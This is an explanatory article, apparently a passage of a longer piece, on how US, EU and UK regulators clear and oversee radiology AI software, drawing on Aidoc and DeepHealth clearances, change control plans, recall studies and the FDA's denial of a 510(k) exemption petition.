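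Later versions of IDx-DR needed much less evidence because they could use the original as a predicate. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared an update in June 2021 based on software and usability testing, with no new clinical data. For version 2.3, the manufacturer ran the software on images from 850 participants in the 2018 trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*).

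Reusing the images allows a fair comparison between versions and is less expensive than collecting new ones. But a company can fit its software to a test set it already knows, even without training on it. For example, it might test ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 200 diseased patients and keep the one with the highest score. Chance alone could raise that version's measured sensitivity by up to about 3 percentage points.

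### Aidoc's foundation-model clearances

In 2025 Aidoc announced the clearance of triage software built on its foundation model, CARE1, and called it the first of its product type. The software flags CT scans that show three or more fresh rib fractures. The matching FDA record appears to be a clearance from 11 December 2024. The summary that the FDA published with it does not mention a foundation model and describes the product as nearly identical to Aidoc's earlier rib fracture software, apart from changes in training and performance.

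Companies write these summaries themselves. This one's conclusion describes the product as triage software for "incidental pulmonary embolism", a phrase apparently left over from another application.

Aidoc tested the rib fracture software on 308 stored scans from five US sites, 104 of them positive according to three senior radiologists. Sensitivity was 95.2%, specificity 95.1% and AUROC 0.972. No clinician used the software in the study.

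In January 2026 the FDA granted a much broader clearance, for software that flags 11 findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, including appendicitis, blocked bowels, kidney stones that obstruct urine, injuries to the liver and spleen, and broken pelvises. The predicate was Aidoc's software for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, which the FDA had cleared in May 2025. Appendicitis and aortic dissection have little in common medically, but the two products were similar enough for a 510(k) because they had the same intended use of alerting staff to an urgent scan.

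The FDA's summary (2026) describes a retrospective study at six US sites. Aidoc used 280 scans for each finding, about half of them positive. Many scans were used for more than one finding, so the study included only 1,769 different scans. Three senior radiologists again supplied the reference standard. The test scans were "distinct in time or center" from the training scans. This is a weaker condition than external validation, because some test scans could have come from hospitals that also supplied training data.

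Aidoc's software had to reach an AUROC above 0.95 for each finding, and 80% sensitivity and specificity. It exceeded these thresholds, with AUROCs from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.00 for spleen injury, sensitivity from 94.0% to 99.3%, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. Alerts took 45 seconds on average, compared with 11 for the predicate device, but the difference hardly matters when scans wait much longer than a minute to be read.

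### False alerts from 11 detectors at once

Each of these specificities looks high, but a hospital runs all 11 detectors on the same patient. If every finding had a specificity of 98% and the errors were independent, the share of scans without any of the findings that would still raise an alert is

1 − 0.98¹¹ = 20%

The FDA summary gives a separate specificity for each finding, and multiplying those instead gives 24%. The summary also lists four other threshold settings, and the table compares the default with the two extremes, again assuming independent errors.

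| Setting | Average sensitivity | Average specificity | Scans with none of the findings that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5% |

If a hospital does 100 of these scans a day and ten show one of the findings, the default setting would produce about ten correct alerts and 21 false ones. The most specific setting would reduce the false alerts to three and the correct ones to nine. The hospital might reasonably accept one more missed finding, because a radiologist will read the scan anyway.

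Aidoc's announcement, published in Imaging Technology News as *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026), gives an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98%, with upper figures of 98.5% and 99.7%. The upper figures match the averages at opposite ends of the table, so a hospital can't have both at once.

The true false-alert rate could be a good deal lower than 24% because the errors are probably not independent. A scan of someone who has recently had bowel surgery might set off the detectors for obstruction, abscess and ischaemia (poor blood supply) together. If the false alarms overlapped as much as possible, only 4.3% of scans without a finding would raise one, which is the rate for abscess alone. If they never overlapped, 27% would, so 24% is near the top of the possible range for these specificities.

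The specificities are also uncertain because each comes from only 126 to 141 negative scans. For diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), specificity is 98.5%, with a confidence interval from 94.7% to 99.8%. Many of the negative scans came from patients with other illnesses, and specificity may be higher or lower at a hospital with a different mix of patients. Aidoc also sells detection of the 11 findings together with three others for which it already had clearance, which adds chances for a false alert.

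Aidoc claims in its announcement that its new product produces roughly one-tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products. The study in the FDA summary compares the product with its predicate only on the time to an alert, so it doesn't test this claim.

### What a clearance covers

In its January decision, the FDA cleared a locked set of detectors, fine-tuned from Aidoc's foundation model, for 11 named findings in adults, and only for triage. Aidoc described the decision as a validation of its foundation-model approach, but the clearance legally covers only those detectors for that use. The same model with a new detector attached is a new product. In February 2026 the FDA separately cleared Aidoc's software for four more CT findings, including pneumothorax and large aortic aneurysms.

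| Aidoc product | Job | US status |
|---|---|---|
| Rib fractures on CT | Triage | Cleared December 2024 |
| Aortic dissection on CT | Triage | Cleared May 2025 |
| 11 findings on body CT | Triage | Cleared January 2026 |
| Four further findings on CT | Triage | Cleared February 2026 |
| First Read, chest X-ray | Report drafting | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| CARE chest X-ray triage | Triage | Breakthrough designation, September 2026 |

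The drafting tool First Read shares its underlying architecture with the cleared abdominal product, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. First Read has not passed the same review, though a hospital manager could easily assume it has. Even a perfect triage result would be little evidence that a drafted paragraph puts the collapsed lung on the correct side.

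DeepHealth needed separate authorisations in the US and Europe for chest X-ray software built on the same foundation model. In September 2026 the company announced 510(k) clearance for a detection aid that marks nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), and abnormalities in the centre of the chest and the space around the lungs. European customers already use the underlying model in a CE-marked product that analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The company may learn a lot about the model from that use, but US hospitals may buy only the version the FDA cleared, for the uses it cleared. DeepHealth presents the model as a base for detecting further findings, and a finding outside the cleared uses would normally need its own submission.

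DeepHealth itself described the clearance as "one of the first," according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026). The four categories are the same as ChestView's, and DeepHealth's parent company, RadNet, bought Gleamer in March 2026. The two products may be related, but neither announcement establishes this, so ChestView's reader study can't be treated as evidence about DeepHealth's software.

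### Changing the software after clearance

Once the FDA has cleared a product, the company needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model on new data can easily have such an effect. This requirement discourages companies from fixing weaknesses quickly, for example when the software performs badly on a make of scanner that a hospital network has bought.

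A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission in advance for changes to its device. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission, provided the new version passes the tests in the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI in December 2024.

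A plan that covers retraining a pneumothorax detector for a new brand of X-ray machine might require at least 200 positive and 200 negative images from that brand, a sensitivity of at least 90%, and no loss of accuracy on the older machines. The company could release a version that met all three conditions, but it could not use the plan to add tumour detection or to turn a triage product into a diagnostic one.

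The test set matters more than the threshold here. A company that retrains every few months and checks each version on the same 400 images will gradually choose versions that suit those images, as in the retinal example. A good plan would need to test on images from new patients from time to time.

The 510k Database, an unofficial copy of the FDA's records, lists such a plan for an Aidoc triage product cleared in November 2025 but none for the company's 11-finding product (510k Database's *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*). According to the same database, the FDA took 112 days to decide on the 11-finding product.

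In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. It covers what a company should tell the FDA about its training and test data, its software's results in different patient groups, and its plans for monitoring the software in use. Drafts like this show what reviewers want, but neither draft nor final guidance binds companies.

The binding duties after marketing are older and more general. According to the clearance letter for its 11-finding product, Aidoc must report device-related adverse events and follow rules on manufacturing quality. These rules work less well for a missed aneurysm than for a pump that stops working, because the hospital has to notice the miss and connect it with the software before anyone can report it. Most cleared products come with no requirement to routinely measure their sensitivity in the hospitals that bought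 them.

### Breakthrough designation

Breakthrough designation is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly disabling conditions. A company can get it before finishing the studies needed for clearance. The 11-finding product received the designation in August 2025 and clearance five months later, so the programme can lead to a quick decision. But *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reports that 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization. That figure probably understates the eventual success rate, because it includes recently designated devices that companies are still testing.

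The results accompanying these announcements are early. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study. It also reports that the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 important findings. Radiologists also need to know how many abnormalities the drafts omit or invent, and how often readers fail to notice these errors, which the second figure doesn't measure. Both this software and First Read remain investigational, and First Read's preliminary results came from a non-randomized comparison.

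The September designation for Aidoc's chest X-ray triage covers lung collapse and pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the centre of the chest. The tool reportedly makes flagging more consistent among readers with different levels of experience (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). The designation does not confirm that claim, which is for the FDA to examine.

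Drafting software is harder to assess than either of these earlier kinds of product. A company can test an appendicitis detector on 280 scans. A tool that writes about more than 100 findings would need 28,000 scan readings for the same kind of test, which still wouldn't check the wording, the side of the body or the comparison with an earlier scan.

### Europe

In the European Union, companies need a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that supplies information for diagnosis is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, a private organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, checks the company's quality system and technical evidence. The EU has no central agency like the FDA that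 publishes a summary of each decision, so outsiders often find it harder to learn how a company tested its product.

The company must write a clinical evaluation and keep updating it with data from use. This is stricter in one respect than the requirements for most US products, because follow-up after marketing is normally required. But the regulation lets the company argue which evidence is sufficient, and for much software that evidence is published literature and retrospective tests.

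Many older products got their CE mark under the previous directive, which let makers of some diagnostic software certify it themselves. Those that meet the transition conditions can stay on sale until the end of 2028. This is one reason the evidence behind CE-marked products varies so widely. Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study for a third of products, while others have been tested in several trials.

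Europe has also gone further than the United States in letting software read X-rays without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues reports on its own for chest X-rays it classifies as normal.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body has to assess. This covers nearly all diagnostic imaging AI. Companies will have to document their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave them until 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline by up to a year, to August 2028, because the technical standards were late.

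A month later the Commission also proposed revising the medical device rules so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers had complained of having to prove similar things twice. The rules do overlap, but the AI Act is more explicit than the device rules about bias in training data, where several of the gaps between patient groups seem to start.

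### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under rules based on the old European directive, and it accepts CE-marked products. Some software that would need a notified body's approval in the EU can therefore still reach British hospitals on the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the rules. The MHRA has said it will move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, it has required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively and report serious incidents faster. Its AI Airlock programme, which began in 2024, lets companies and the agency try ways of testing products that don't fit the existing rules well.

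NICE separately assesses whether the health service should use a product that is already legal to sell. Its conclusions differ between tasks even when the software is similar.

In 2023 the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend AI for chest X-rays of patients referred by their family doctor with possible lung cancer. It asked for more research and said that hospitals already using such software should do so only as part of an evaluation. LungIMPACT has since provided some of that research, and its result does not support adopting the software to reorder the reading list.

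NICE was more favourable about AI for detecting fractures, and in January 2025 it recommended four products for use in urgent care while hospitals collect further evidence. In emergency departments, a doctor or nurse often acts on an X-ray before a radiologist or radiographer reports it. The AI can help with that first reading, and the later report catches many of the AI's mistakes. NICE judged that this made early use reasonable, though most of the evidence was on accuracy. Its December 2026 draft on prostate MRI was similarly favourable.

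A company with a CE mark can sell to British hospitals without a NICE recommendation, but NICE's view matters in practice because hospitals with tight budgets want a reason to buy the product.

### Published validation and recalls

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized. Only 22 had been tested in a randomized trial, and 226 (43%) had no published clinical evidence. The FDA may have seen data on those 226, since companies submit more than they publish, but a hospital can't check unpublished evidence before it buys a device.

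*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 authorized devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of authorization. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, and Lee and colleagues suggest that testing on patients before marketing might have caught some of the faults.

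That is plausible, but the link could have other causes. A recall can be a small software correction. Companies recall products when someone notices a fault, which is more likely when hundreds of hospitals use the software. Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which fits this explanation, although investor pressure to launch early could also play a part.

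A low recall rate doesn't prove that devices are safe either. Software that misses 15% of aneurysms, the rate implied by the Northwell figures, is performing as its maker described, so those misses aren't grounds for a recall. A scanner upgrade could raise the miss rate to 40% at one hospital, and the FDA might never learn of it.

### The dispute over exempting radiology software

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt much of the imaging software used for triage, detection and diagnosis from 510(k) review. To qualify, a company would need one earlier clearance and a plan for monitoring, transparency and training (AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). For detection and diagnosis software, a clearance under any of three device types would suffice, so a company with cleared fracture software could in principle have sold a cancer classifier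 without prior review.

Harrison.ai argues that delay also harms patients. *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company's case for the petition, projects a US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe, and blames regulation for the low use. The shortage is a serious reason to want useful tools quickly. But at least 255 radiology AI products got through the 510(k) process in 2025, and low use has other possible causes, such as the lack of payment for AI. The trials so far also give hospitals only limited reasons to hurry.

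A better argument for lighter review is that new reviews often repeat earlier ones. Aidoc tested its 11 detectors in much the same way as its rib fracture software. A twelfth test with another 280 stored scans would add little to what a hospital could learn by running the software silently on its own patients for a few months.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful, citing the relative lack of prospective trials. The American College of Radiology set out conditions if the FDA went ahead with the exemption, including narrower eligibility, qualified users, more public information about each device, and continued participation in outside registries (AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*).

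The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency, in its reply, said it had put on hold every application over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software, which undercuts the idea that one clearance proves a company can test its next product properly. The holds don't show that the products were unsafe, since a hold means only that the FDA wanted answers before it decided.

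The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice when the software got worse. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. For other diseases, the true diagnosis may become known only after the software has contributed to a mistake. The agency's other reasons for denying the petition included the limits of monitoring after marketing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans instead, which would speed up updates to a cleared product but not the launch of a new one.

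Requiring a randomized trial for every product would overcorrect. LungIMPACT needed more than 93,000 X-rays to test one use of one product, and few companies would pay for 11 trials of that size to sell alerts for conditions such as appendicitis and spleen injuries. Developers would probably concentrate on common diseases and neglect rare ones, which may be where a tired radiologist most needs help.

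The FDA was right to keep the premarket test, because the exemption would have replaced a modest check with monitoring plans that the agency couldn't assess from the petition. The larger gap is in oversight after marketing, because a test on 280 stored scans can't show how the detector will perform two years later on a new scanner. The registries that the American College of Radiology asked for would help show this, whether or not a product needs a 510(k).
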